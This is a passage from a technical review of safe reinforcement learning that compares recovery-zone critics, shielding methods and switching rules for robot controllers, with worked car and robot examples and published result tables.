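SEVI was not part of this test, but its uncertainty estimate also depends on how much training data the critic had for similar observations. The estimate would probably also stay low on a slippery floor that looks like an ordinary one.

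Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the world model's predictions with the sensor readings that follow. When recent predictions have been poor, the filter checks a wider range of possible next states and uses the worst safety value among them. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested it on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, where a miss counts as a failure. They replayed recorded throws, including 20 failed ones in which the filters received out-of-date camera images. The best competing filter prevented half as many of these failures as theirs did. Their method can react only after the world departs from the model's predictions, so it can help only if an error appears while recovery is still possible. In simulation, it also left more tasks unfinished when the world model no longer matched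 the environment.

### Checking a recovery before each action

Another approach avoids estimating risk and tests directly whether the recovery policy could still bring the agent back. Model predictive shielding, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), does this by simulation before each action:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
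2. A model of the system predicts the state that the action leads to.
3. From that state, the model simulates the recovery policy, usually called the backup policy in this literature, for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the simulated path never violates a constraint and ends in a region where the backup policy can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still, the agent executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

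If the agent starts in a state from which the backup policy works, it always has a tested recovery path. Before taking a new action, it checks that the backup policy would still succeed afterwards. If the check fails, it follows the path that the previous check found safe.

When the car with half-second steps is 55 m from the wall, the model predicts that holding its speed for one more step will leave 45 m. Braking takes 40 m, so the car may continue. At 45 m, another step would leave only 35 m, so the check fails, the backup policy brakes, and the car stops 5 m from the wall. The designer does not have to choose γ or ε, and the rarity of crashes in the training data does not matter.

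The result depends on the model's accuracy. If the model uses a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² but the real brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the check still makes the same decisions, so the car starts braking 45 m from the wall. It needs 50 m to stop and hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup policy would succeed after one more step of the task policy. A related method called gatekeeper also tries later switching times and uses the latest one that works. Suppose a car is about to cross a railway line and braking now would leave it standing on the tracks. A check that considers only the next step rejects the task policy's action, although driving on for two seconds and braking on the far side would be safe. Kim and colleagues, in their review of backup-based filters, prove that gatekeeper leaves the task policy in control wherever model predictive shielding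 does, and sometimes in more states. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) adds bounds on how much performance the method gives up.

Both methods need a great deal of prior knowledge. The designer must supply a model of how the system moves, a backup policy, and a final region where that policy is known to remain safe. The check also needs the locations of obstacles to detect violations in simulated states. The simulation must be long enough for the backup policy to reach the final region; otherwise, the check rejects actions from which the agent could have recovered.

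Noise makes the check harder. The original method assumes an exact model and one predictable outcome for each action. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to random disturbances, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* argues that the extension relies on shortcuts that break the guarantee.

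The latter work learns its model, a Gaussian process, from the agent's own experience. The model predicts a range of possible next states, which widens where data are scarce. The agent takes the task policy's action only if the predicted range stays safe with high probability all the way back to the final region. If the model's ranges are accurate, this gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. The designer must still supply the backup policy and the final region, and the method assumes disturbances have a known maximum size.

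A forward check that uses a learned model can also underestimate risk. In the rice-pouring experiment, a learned world model simulated the next 16 steps, yet the camera-only version still rated most of the spills as unlikely. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest a simpler look-ahead for Recovery RL, in which the learned model predicts a few steps and the agent checks whether they enter the recovery zone. This could give an earlier alarm if the critic scores the later states correctly, but it does not help if the critic underestimates the risk there too.

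## Zones that are too large: a task policy that rarely acts

Suppose the car has to deliver goods to a loading bay 20 m from the wall. It can stop from 5 m/s in 2.5 m, so it could safely drive to the bay at that speed. However, its critic learned from crashes that all happened at 20 m/s, and the critic's scores depend only on the distance to the wall. The recovery zone therefore starts 100 m from the wall at any speed. When the car reaches the zone at 20 m/s, the recovery policy brakes and the car stops 60 m from the wall. From there, every proposal to drive on falls in the zone, even at walking pace, so the recovery policy keeps the brakes on and the car never reaches the bay.

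This failure shows up in the return (the total reward of an episode) and in the intervention rate, which is 100% from the moment the car enters the zone. Counting violations does not reveal it, because the car never hits anything.

The damage depends on where the error is as well as its size. Suppose a small robot can reach its goal only through a corridor 2 m wide. If the zone extends 0.9 m from each wall, the robot can still get through the remaining 0.2 m strip. Extending the zone by another 0.1 m on each side closes the corridor. A much larger error in a corner that the robot never needs to visit does no harm.

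Goodall and Belardinelli's benchmark results show that an agent can stay safe while failing at its task, although the agents that did this had no recovery policy. In Bridge Crossing, an agent must reach a goal on a 20 × 20 grid without stepping into lava, and random moves replace 4% of its own. Three methods that train a single policy under a cost limit avoided the lava in 94% to 98% of episodes, but their average return was zero, which means they never reached the goal. In Media Streaming, an agent must keep a data buffer from running empty and receives a penalty of 1 each time it fills the buffer at the fast rate. One method never let the buffer run empty, but it chose the fast rate on all 40 steps, which gives the worst possible return. RECREG met the safety target of 96% with little more than half that total penalty.

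### Whose safety the critic measures

A safety critic scores an action by assuming that a particular policy acts afterwards, and the choice of policy can make a large difference to the zone. For the car with half-second steps, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, we can compare two exact critics. One assumes that the task policy stays in control and holds its speed until the crash. The other assumes that the recovery policy brakes from the next step on.

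| Speed | Zone starts at, critic of the task policy | Zone starts at, critic of the recovery policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m/s | 100 m | 50 m |
| 5 m/s | 25 m | 5 m |

The first column follows from the warning time, which is 10 steps at these settings. The second is the stopping distance plus the distance covered in one more step. Both critics take speed into account and neither makes an error, but the first still keeps a car moving at 5 m/s out of the loading bay because its score assumes that nothing will stop the car, when the recovery policy can.

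Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times, concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous and stops practising on them. With an expert on board who can take over in time, the beginner could keep practising.

They describe Recovery RL's critic as measuring the safety of the task policy, which is not quite how Thananjeyan and colleagues define it. Their critic scores the composite policy and trains on the actions the agent actually executes, so it does take the recovery policy into account. For the car, an exact critic of the composite policy would give the same edge as a critic of the recovery policy, because braking always comes in time and the score stays 0 until braking would be too late.

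When outcomes are noisy, a critic of the composite policy can estimate a higher risk than a critic of the recovery policy. The composite policy returns control to the task policy whenever a proposal passes the test, so its critic also includes the risks that the task policy will be allowed to take later. If the task policy is about to take five actions in a row, each with a 5% chance of a crash, the composite policy's risk is about 23% before discounting. A critic of the recovery policy includes only the 5% for the first action plus whatever risk remains once the recovery policy takes over. The composite policy's critic may therefore block the first action because of later risks that the recovery policy could avoid. Training can increase the difference because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the task policy has learned nothing yet during the offline stage, so a critic that includes its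 future actions overestimates the danger.

*Failure-Aware RL* still uses the task policy's own risk as a test, with predictions that assume the task policy stays in control.

### DEA-RRL: scoring the recovery policy instead

Zhang and colleagues' method, DEA-RRL, trains the critic on the recovery policy alone. They prove that this can only enlarge the set of permitted actions. Let Q* be the risk of an action when the best possible recovery policy acts afterwards. No policy has a lower risk, so for any other policy π,

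Q*(s,a) ≤ Qπ(s,a)

If an action passes the test under Qπ, its score is below ε. Its score under Q* is then also below ε, so it passes that test too. The argument works for any π, including the composite policy, and it does not require predictable outcomes. (Their stronger result, that the threshold γᴴ keeps the agent out of dead ends, does.)

However, the proof requires the recovery policy to be optimal. A half-trained recovery policy can be worse than the task policy in some states, for example if it brakes where the task policy would steer around the obstacle. In those states, a critic of the recovery policy blocks more actions than a critic of the task policy. The proof also does not show that a larger permitted set is equally safe when outcomes are random, since each additional action can carry a risk of up to ε.

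Zhang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks in which a robot drives or walks to a goal while avoiding hazard areas, and any violation ends the episode. They trained the critic and the recovery policy on 2 million recorded steps. Half came from training an ordinary agent and half from random actions, which they added because the ordinary agent's failures were too similar. They kept only the last 100 steps before each violation, and froze the critic and the recovery policy before the task policy started to learn. They tuned the thresholds so that DEA-RRL and Recovery RL would be about equally safe during training.

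In PointGoal1, DEA-RRL reached an average return of 14.1, about 12 times Recovery RL's 1.2, the largest ratio in any of the tasks. DEA-RRL also had fewer violations in training (236 against 408). In CarGoal1, the returns were 15.4 for DEA-RRL and 1.8 for Recovery RL. In the simplest task, StaticEnv, the two methods had nearly the same return, presumably because the larger zone left enough room to reach the goal.

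A second experiment comes closer to isolating the zone's effect. The researchers took task policies trained without any safety constraint, attached each method's pretrained critic and recovery policy, and ran 500 test episodes. The task policy is the same within each row of the table.

| Task | Intervention rate, Recovery RL | Intervention rate, DEA-RRL | Return, Recovery RL | Return, DEA-RRL | Violation rate, Recovery RL | Violation rate, DEA-RRL |
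| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StaticEnv | 42% | 1% | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0% | 0% |
| DynamicEnv | 67% | 24% | 1.9 | 18.8 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| PointGoal1 | 55% | 28% | 5.5 | 10.6 | 11.6% | 0% |
| CarGoal1 | 61% | 33% | 0.1 | 8.2 | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 99% | 78% | 0.8 | 13.3 | 0% | 0.2% |

Without a filter, the same task policies violated the constraint in 4% of episodes in StaticEnv and 91% in DoggoGoal1, so most of DEA-RRL's interventions in DoggoGoal1 may have been necessary. With Recovery RL's critic, the four-legged robot in DoggoGoal1 was safe because the task policy hardly ever acted. With DEA-RRL, the return on the same task was high even though the recovery policy acted on 78% of steps, so the intervention rate alone is not enough to judge a zone.

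These numbers probably overstate the effect of the change of critic alone. The baseline is Recovery RL as Zhang and colleagues describe it, with a critic that measures the task policy's safety, and Thananjeyan and colleagues' composite critic might have done better. DEA-RRL also trains its critic differently. It avoids evaluating the critic on actions absent from the recordings, because errors on such actions build up as the recursion passes them backwards. In a separate comparison at ε = 0.7, the researchers changed only which policy's safety Recovery RL's critic measured. This made Recovery RL much less cautious, but the intervention rate was still high and the return low, which they attribute to unrecorded actions, so both changes seem to be needed.

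### Why the error can persist

When the critic underestimates an action's risk, the agent takes the action, a violation follows and the critic learns from it. An overestimate persists because the agent never takes the action and so never collects the data that could correct it.

In Recovery RL, the critic's memory stores the actions that the agent executed, not the ones the task policy proposed, so it has no record of what a blocked action would have done. The car waiting 60 m from the wall collects thousands of steps of experience with its brakes on and none of driving slowly towards the bay. Experience from outside the zone can still correct some of the error. When training lowers a neural network's scores for harmless actions near the edge, it often lowers the scores just inside the edge as well, and the zone may shrink step by step. A frozen critic, as in DEA-RRL, can't be corrected this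 way, so the offline data have to cover everything the task will need.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed the same trap in an agent with a single policy. The agent has to cross a small island on a grid, and entering the water ends the episode with a penalty. It sees an image of the whole grid, which has one of four layouts. After some early penalties, the agent's value estimates were low for every state, even those away from the water. The agent explored less and less, and eventually moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit. When the researchers added each cell's distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, it learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and found the best route.

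That distance is not normally available, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps away the next violation is. The network learns from all of the agent's past experience, including experience from earlier policies, and its prediction becomes part of the agent's input. This improved safety and learning speed in four larger simulated tasks. They did not test it with a recovery zone, where the task policy would still lack the experience it misses when the recovery policy acts instead.

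McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) describe another case in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A maze has two routes to the goal. The short one has a small chance of a very high cost, because a guard may appear, and the long one has a fixed cost within the permitted limit. An agent that judges actions by their worst outcomes should take the long route, but when the guard was rare enough, the agent took neither. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it properly.

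Their remedy is to explore using optimistic cost estimates. Several critics estimate the cost of each action, and a separate exploration policy uses the average of these estimates minus a multiple of their disagreement. This makes the estimate for an action with an uncertain cost low enough for the agent to try it, which produces the data needed to estimate its cost more accurately. With this change, the agent found the long route.

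Shithil and Liu's SEVI, by contrast, counts an action as part of the recovery zone when the critic has little data on it. This prevents accidents in unfamiliar situations, but it also keeps those situations unfamiliar, because the recovery policy replaces the actions that would provide the missing data. SEVI's recovery policy learned to stay close to the corrective actions that people demonstrated, so it is unlikely to try the replaced actions either. Optimism suits tasks where the agent may accumulate some cost before reaching a limit, but it is much harder to justify if a single violation can break the robot.

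The same conflict appears in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), where a safety policy protects a policy that learns to reach many goals. In a cart-pole task, the agent explored very unsafely at the highest thresholds but covered more of the state space.

### RECREG: a permitted set that grows with the recovery policy

Goodall and Belardinelli also object to scoring the composite policy. RECREG instead checks each step as if the current recovery policy acts next. As the recovery policy improves, more actions pass the check, and the set of permitted actions approaches the largest set that meets the threshold.

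The method has three versions. The exact version uses the true probability of every outcome of every action. The model-based version estimates these probabilities by counting observed outcomes, and the model-free version learns the risk directly, without estimating them.

The main safety theorem bounds the probability of a violation in a whole episode by ε. It assumes that the recovery policy's own risk from every starting state is below ε, that the thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε, and that the check is correct. It holds for any task policy, and the recovery policy does not have to be optimal. The proof is based on the last step on which the task policy acted. The recovery policy controls everything after that step, so the remaining risk is below the step's threshold, and the earlier thresholds cover the risks taken earlier.

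But the proof appears to miss a case. Suppose ε is 5%. On the first step, the check rejects the task policy's proposal and the recovery policy acts, with a 4.9% chance of a violation. If no violation occurs, the task policy then takes an action with a 2% risk, which is below that step's threshold. The total risk is about 6.8%, although all the assumptions hold. Adding the recovery policy's risk from the starting state to the sum of the thresholds gives a bound that covers this case, so the true limit can be up to twice the stated one.

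When the agent has to learn the probabilities, the guarantee requires a very large amount of experience. In the model-based version, the agent must visit every state-action pair a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps the check looks ahead and ε′ is the tolerated error. With the Bridge Crossing settings (H = 4, ε′ = 0.0005 and 400 states), this is about 26 billion visits to each pair, before a constant and a logarithmic factor. The experiments cannot have included nearly that many visits, so their results show how the method performs without the guarantee.

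A further theorem states that the permitted set converges to the largest possible one and that the task policy becomes optimal within it. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which an oversized zone prevents. In the experiments, the recovery policy chose some of its actions at random during training, so it could provide part of this experience, though with some extra risk. The proof also starts the recovery policy's risk estimates at zero, so early errors are mostly underestimates of risk, which violations correct.

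In Bridge Crossing, both learned versions reached the goal in more than 99% of episodes while staying above the safety target of 95%. A small Pacman game with 8,124 states was harder. The agent has to eat one piece of food while avoiding a ghost, and the safety target is 99%.

| Version of RECREG | Average return (maximum 1) | Episodes without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.995 | 99.7% |
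| Model-based | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| Model-free | 0.912 | 89.4% |

The exact version shows that the agent can almost always get the food safely. The model-based version came close to the safety target but rarely got the food, as one would expect if its zone was too large. The model-free version usually got the food, but the ghost caught it in more than a tenth of episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli say such deviations occur mainly in larger state spaces, where estimation and exploration are harder.

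Their version for image inputs simulates the next steps with a learned world model. In the Atari game Seaquest, it scored higher than an unconstrained agent under both safety rules they tried. In three robot navigation tasks, it cut violations by about 90%, but in the two harder ones it lost more than half of the return (7.9 against 20.6 and 7.6 against 17.4). Scoring the recovery policy evidently does not guarantee a small loss of performance.

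Recovery RL is one of the baselines in the grid tasks, but the comparison provides little evidence about which policy's safety a critic should measure. In Bridge Crossing, its threshold was 0.000125, the permitted risk of 5% divided equally among 400 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli themselves call this rule typically too conservative. On a cell beside the lava, the chance of slipping into the lava on the next step is at least 0.8%, more than 60 times the threshold. With an accurate critic, Recovery RL would therefore have blocked every move onto such a cell, whichever policy the critic evaluated.

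### When the new critic permits too much

An oversized zone also gives a weak recovery policy more distance to stop the car. If the recovery policy takes over 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the car stops in time even braking at only 2 m/s². With a critic based on braking at 5 m/s², the edge of the zone is 50 m from the wall. If the trained policy brakes at 4 m/s², the car may hold its speed for one more step, start braking with 40 m left and hit the wall at about 9 m/s. A critic based on the trained policy's actual braking would have put the edge at 60 m.

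The danger is therefore that the critic scores a better recovery policy than the one that will take control. This can happen in DEA-RRL, because its critic estimates the risk of continuing with the safest actions in the recordings rather than the actions that the trained recovery policy chooses. Zhang and colleagues also tried a recovery policy that could only choose recorded actions, but it was unsafe because in some states the recordings contained no safe action.

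The complete method was not always safer than Recovery RL either. After training in CarGoal1, DEA-RRL violated the constraint in 9.1% of test episodes and Recovery RL in 4.3%. When the researchers attached the two methods to task policies trained only on recorded data, the rates were 11.6% for DEA-RRL and 9.4% for Recovery RL in CarGoal1, and 7.8% and 0.8% in DynamicEnv. DEA-RRL's returns with these policies were far higher (10.8 against 0.1 in CarGoal1 and 19.4 against 1.5 in DynamicEnv), so a designer would have to decide how many additional violations to accept for that performance.

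## Repeated switching at the edge of the zone

A robot moves 10 cm per step, and its goal lies directly behind an obstacle. Its recovery zone contains every move that would bring it within 50 cm of the obstacle. The task policy always proposes a step straight towards the goal, and the recovery policy always backs straight away from the obstacle. The robot is now 55 cm from the obstacle.

1. The task policy proposes a step forward, which would leave 45 cm. The move is in the zone, so the recovery policy takes over and the robot backs up to 65 cm.
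2. The task policy proposes a step forward again. This would leave 55 cm, which is outside the zone, so the robot executes it.
3. The robot is back at 55 cm and the cycle starts again.

The robot never hits the obstacle and never reaches the goal. The intervention rate is 50%, and control changes hands at every step.

The loop persists because Recovery RL's switching rule has no memory. If both policies are fixed and outcomes are predictable, a robot that returns to an earlier state will repeat everything it did from there. Only noise or further training can break the cycle.

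### Switching at a correct boundary

The edge in this example is in the right place if the robot skids and needs 50 cm to stop. The robot still gets stuck, because the two policies choose opposite actions at the edge and neither steers around the obstacle.

Control engineers call this rapid switching chattering, and it also occurs when the boundary is calculated from known equations. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) describes a controller that switches to a safety mode only at the boundary of a set in which it can guarantee safety. With exact arithmetic and a worst-case disturbance, the safety mode holds the system on the boundary without chattering. In a simulation, however, rounding errors are enough to push the system back and forth across the boundary. A disturbance that alternately pushes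 inwards and outwards can also make the controller switch as fast as the disturbance changes direction.

Repeated takeovers can be the right behaviour. In the Refuel task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), an agent must reach a goal without running out of fuel, and its moves have uncertain outcomes. A safety filter sends it back to recharge just before it could stray too far from a recharging station. The agent may need several attempts before its moves turn out well enough to reach the goal. In very short episodes, the filtered agent never reaches it, and an agent without the filter does better by risking running out of fuel. This disadvantage disappears in longer episodes.

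A badly placed edge makes repeated switching worse. A zone that is too large may also block the way around the obstacle, so a task policy that has learned the detour still runs into the edge. If the zone is too small, every visit to the edge risks a violation. With a 1% chance of a violation per visit and a visit every two steps, the small robot has about a 40% chance of a violation within 100 steps.

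Errors that vary from step to step, for example because of noisy camera images, can cause switching even when the robot barely moves. Suppose the correct score is exactly ε and each step's error is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Control then switches between policies on half of all steps, on average. A high γ widens the region where this can happen, because it gives neighbouring states nearly the same score.

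### The "adversarial phenomenon"

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) reports the loop in a system that uses Recovery RL's switching rule. A simulated robot had to reach a target among obstacles, with random start and target positions. The paper calls the conflict between the two policies the "adversarial phenomenon", which typically appears when an obstacle stands between the robot and the target. When the obstacle is behind the robot, both policies move the robot towards the target, and the takeovers speed up learning.

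In their experiments, the robot could get stuck around one point even after the policies had been trained to convergence, probably because the loop barely reduces the task policy's reward. If the small robot earns reward for every centimetre of progress, a step forward and a step back add up to zero. The detour starts with sideways steps that earn nothing or even lose reward, so if the task policy has never completed the detour, nothing in its training favours those steps.

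The choice of critic may also have contributed. Wang, Yuan and Ren trained their critic on a policy that acts at random. Such a critic probably overestimates the danger and moves the edge of the zone outwards. They also tried a critic of the recovery policy, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, but it led to less reward and more violations. Its scores fell unevenly with distance from an obstacle. A policy that learns to avoid danger from the start may encounter too few violations to train a good critic.

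Their remedy adds an auxiliary reward to the task policy's ordinary reward r:

r + α · f(Q(s,a)) · ⟨a, a_rec⟩

Here a is the task policy's proposed action, a_rec is the recovery policy's action, and α sets the size of the extra term. The function f rises smoothly from near 0 at low risk to about 1 at high risk, so the term has little effect when risk is low. The last factor is the dot product of the two actions, which is positive when they point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions.

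If each of the small robot's actions is a movement of length 1 and f is 1, a proposal to move towards the obstacle receives a penalty of α, a sideways step receives no penalty, and a step back receives a reward of α. The loop now incurs a penalty, and the first step of the detour is better than pushing forward.

Wang, Yuan and Ren tested two versions of f. The first results column in the table gives average reward divided by average cost during training, where cost is the number of steps spent in violation. For the other two columns, they switched the recovery policy off after training and ran the task policy alone.

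| Training method | Reward-to-cost ratio in training | Reward, task policy alone | Cost, task policy alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety measures | 1.32 | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Takeovers | 2.56 | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Takeovers and auxiliary reward, sigmoid f | 2.68 | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Takeovers and auxiliary reward, Gaussian f | 2.67 | 22.6 | 5.8 |

During training, the auxiliary reward improved the ratio by only about 4%. The sigmoid version did worse than takeovers without the auxiliary reward on a second measure, the highest reward divided by the highest cost (1.05 against 1.23). The benefit was much clearer when the task policy acted alone. Its cost fell by 46% with the sigmoid version and 28% with the Gaussian one, while its reward fell by about 5%.

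The task policy had therefore learned to avoid danger by itself, and it would presumably trigger fewer takeovers. But the experiment does not show directly that the loop became rarer, because no switching can happen while the recovery policy is off, and the researchers did not count switches during training. The auxiliary reward could not replace takeovers, because without them the agent was safer than an unconstrained one but still not safe enough during training.

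The extra term could also encourage risk-taking. Wang, Yuan and Ren prove that if α is large enough, the best action at high risk is the recovery action, but their proof covers only the next step. A policy that plans further ahead could in principle enter a risky area on purpose to collect the bonus for backing out.

Daneshmand and colleagues also train the task policy to need fewer recoveries, but they set the safe region by hand. In their tests, SafeExplorer left that region 2.1 to 4.2 times less often than a variant trained without a gate based on how recoveries turned out.

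### Switching that fades with training

Shithil and Liu report that SEVI, which also hands over control when its critic lacks evidence, can switch repeatedly near failure boundaries early in training, while the task policy keeps proposing actions that fail the check. They infer from the falling intervention rate in one representative run of the USB task that this switching becomes less frequent. The inference is plausible but indirect, because an intervention rate of 50% could mean one long takeover or a change of control at every step.

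After 175 minutes of that run, SEVI succeeded in 84% of attempts with a cycle time of 7.6 seconds, compared with 69% and 11.4 seconds for the version with an ordinary critic. Less time lost at the edge might explain part of the difference, but so might a better task policy.

Switching faded with SEVI, whereas Wang, Yuan and Ren's robot could stay stuck. SEVI's task policy started with 50 successful demonstrations of the task, which may matter more than any difference between the critics. Shithil and Liu still list repeated switching among SEVI's limitations and leave better switching mechanisms to future work.

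### How switching can cause a violation

A loop at the edge can do more than waste time, because two policies that are each stable can become unstable when they alternate. Lu and Mo (2021), in *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee*, give a small example. Two numbers describe how far a system has strayed from its target, and each step multiplies them by one of two matrices:

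A₀ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

A₁ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

Let A₀ describe the system under the recovery policy and A₁ the system under the task policy. A₀ halves both numbers and then adds twice the old second number to the first. Starting from (0, 1), it gives (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.06). The first number initially grows, but the second halves at every step, so the growth soon stops and the system returns to its target. A₁ does the same with the two numbers swapped.

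If the policies alternate, the temporary growth never gets a chance to die out:

(0, 1) → (2, 0.5) → (1, 4.25) → (9, 2.1) → (4.5, 19.1)

A₀ enlarges the first number, and A₁ then uses it to enlarge the second. Two steps together multiply the state by

A₁A₀ = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]]

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is about 4.5, so a state along the direction (1, 4.24) grows about 4.5-fold every two steps. Almost any starting state soon lines up with that direction.

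A real switching rule depends on the state rather than alternating blindly. Lu and Mo simulate one that applies A₀ for a single step whenever the length of the state is at least 1, and A₁ otherwise. The state can't grow without limit under this rule, because A₀ applies whenever the state is large. But the state never settles. Starting from (0.1, 1), its length repeatedly drops below 1 and then rises to about 3. If reaching a length of 2.5 counts as a violation, the switching rule causes one on the seventh step, although neither policy alone would cause one from the same starting point.

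The matrices are chosen to make the effect large, so the example proves that switching can be dangerous but doesn't show how often it is. It also shows that testing the task policy and the recovery policy separately is not enough to rule out this danger.

Rapid switching can also invalidate the model behind a safety guarantee. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) studies filters that use a model to find the smallest change to a proposed action that keeps the system safe. The guarantee holds only if the model's error stays below a known bound, which engineers estimate from test movements. If those tests did not include abrupt back-and-forth commands, the error during rapid switching may exceed the bound. The filter also tends to let the system get very close to the limit and then correct it sharply, which can also push the error past the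 bound.

An accurate model does not prevent chattering. The standard filter chattered in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, even though the researchers deliberately used a very accurate model.

### Repairs that delay the return of control

The most direct fix is to use two thresholds. The recovery policy takes over when the risk score exceeds the entry threshold and gives control back only when the score falls below a lower exit threshold. Between the two, whichever policy is in control stays in control. Errors in the score then no longer cause a switch, provided they are smaller than the gap between the thresholds.

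Suppose the small robot's entry distance stays at 50 cm, but control returns to the task policy only when its proposed step would leave the robot at least 80 cm from the obstacle. After a takeover at 55 cm, the robot backs up to 95 cm, and the task policy then drives it forward to 55 cm again. The cycle now takes eight steps instead of two, so control changes hands a quarter as often. Using two thresholds therefore reduces chattering, but the intervention rate is still 50%, and the robot still never reaches the goal because neither policy has a way around the obstacle.

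With a learned critic, the number of steps between the entry and exit thresholds also depends on γ. When a violation is certain, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.2 are only 1.8 steps apart at γ = 0.8, while thresholds of 0.65 and 0.55 are about 17 steps apart at γ = 0.99. If the recovery policy cannot bring the score below the exit threshold, it keeps control forever, so using separate thresholds can make an oversized zone more harmful.

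*Safety Control of Uncertain MIMO Systems Using Dynamic Output Feedback Barrier Pairs* (He and Tanaka, 2023) uses separate entry and exit thresholds in a controller designed from equations. The safety controller provably brings the system below the exit threshold eventually, which cannot be assumed of a learned recovery policy. A wider gap between the thresholds sends the system further back each time it meets the limit. Lowering the entry threshold makes the controller less sensitive to noise but shrinks the region the system can use.

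The closest test with a learned trigger comes from imitation learning, where a robot learns to copy a supervisor. In *LazyDAgger* (2021), a classifier predicts how much the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's. The supervisor takes over when the predicted difference exceeds one threshold and hands back control when the actual difference falls below a second, lower threshold. In simulation, this led to far fewer switches than with the other methods compared. According to *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the interventions also became longer and more informative.

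This supports using two thresholds to reduce switching around a learned boundary, but the trigger measured disagreement with a supervisor rather than estimating the risk of a violation. The supervisor was also a competent fallback. While the supervisor acts, the robot can compare its own proposed action with the supervisor's, so the exit test does not depend on the classifier's errors. A recovery policy does not allow this kind of check, because the true risk of the task policy's proposed action remains unknown.

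A minimum recovery duration works similarly, but it counts steps instead of using a second threshold. In Lu and Mo's simulation, applying A₀ for two steps at a time instead of one stopped the oscillation. The number of steps needed depends on the switching rule. If a single step of A₁ followed the recovery steps whatever the state, A₀ would have to act for at least six steps at a time for the state to shrink.

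The full method must learn the equations of the system it controls, and its fallback stops applying the learned controller's input. The fallback lasts longer over time, about 7 steps after 1,000 steps of operation and 14 after a million. The threshold for using it also rises, so these interruptions reduce long-run performance only slightly. The proof assumes that the equations are linear and that the system is stable when left alone. A robot that must keep moving to avoid falling, for instance, does not meet the second condition.

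Requiring the task policy to run for a minimum time would be dangerous, since it could delay an urgent takeover. Kaynama and colleagues reject a minimum time in each mode because their controller would no longer guarantee safety. Even a minimum that applies only to the recovery policy gives that policy more time to cause a violation if it is unreliable.

### Repairs that intervene earlier

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce chattering by making the filter account for future corrections. The standard filter minimises only its next correction, so it doesn't intervene until the last moment. Their version simulates the controller on the model and minimises the weighted sum of the next M corrections, so it makes a small correction now if that avoids a series of large ones later.

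They tested it on a small drone. The assigned path extended 1.5 m to either side of the starting point, but the drone had to stay within 0.75 m. The drone flew the path five times with each filter. The table gives averages, and the total number of time steps was 497.

| Filter | Abruptness of commands | Largest correction | Steps with a correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 30.3 | 0.46 m | 76 |
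| Standard, with a penalty on changing commands | 15.9 | 0.44 m | 299 |
| Looking 5 steps ahead | 13.7 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| Looking 10 steps ahead | 6.2 | 0.30 m | 194 |

With a look-ahead of ten steps (0.4 seconds), the drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. However, the filter made corrections in two and a half times as many steps, and in the cart simulation the calculation took about 60% longer. Penalising abrupt commands directly was less effective and also made the filter alter rapid movements that were safe.

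Some controllers in the simulations were reinforcement learning policies, so the method works with a learned task policy. The filter, however, used a known model and known limits. With a learned zone, the look-ahead would depend on a learned model and a critic, and errors in either could cause it to misplace the edge or miss it.

Gradual blending avoids an abrupt change of control altogether. Kaynama and colleagues execute a weighted average of the two actions:

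(1 − β) · task action + β · recovery action

The weight β is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary. The system therefore approaches the boundary more and more slowly instead of crossing it repeatedly, and small arithmetic errors are much less likely to cause a switch. He and Tanaka suggest a similar formula for cases where the entry and exit thresholds are close together. Both proposals come from control theory and assume known equations. Experiments on blending in reinforcement learning are discussed below, with the effects of takeovers on learning.

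Averaging two good actions can produce a bad one. If the task policy steers left around a tree and the recovery policy steers right, weighting them equally sends the car straight into the tree. Blending also leaves the small robot stuck. Where β is 0.5, a step forward and a step back cancel out, so the robot stands still instead of stepping back and forth.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) proves that such standstills also occur with filters that adjust the proposed action continuously. The filter can create new resting points away from the target, and some of them are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push. This can happen even when the safe region is convex and there is no obstacle to go around. Smooth commands are therefore not evidence that the task policy can make progress.

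## Violations while the recovery policy is in control

In most of Recovery RL's tasks, the recovery policy was already acting when a violation happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked which policy was in control at each violation, and the table gives the share that happened under the recovery policy for the model-free and model-based versions.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
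| --- | --- | --- |
| Block lifting (Object Extraction) | 95% | 98% |
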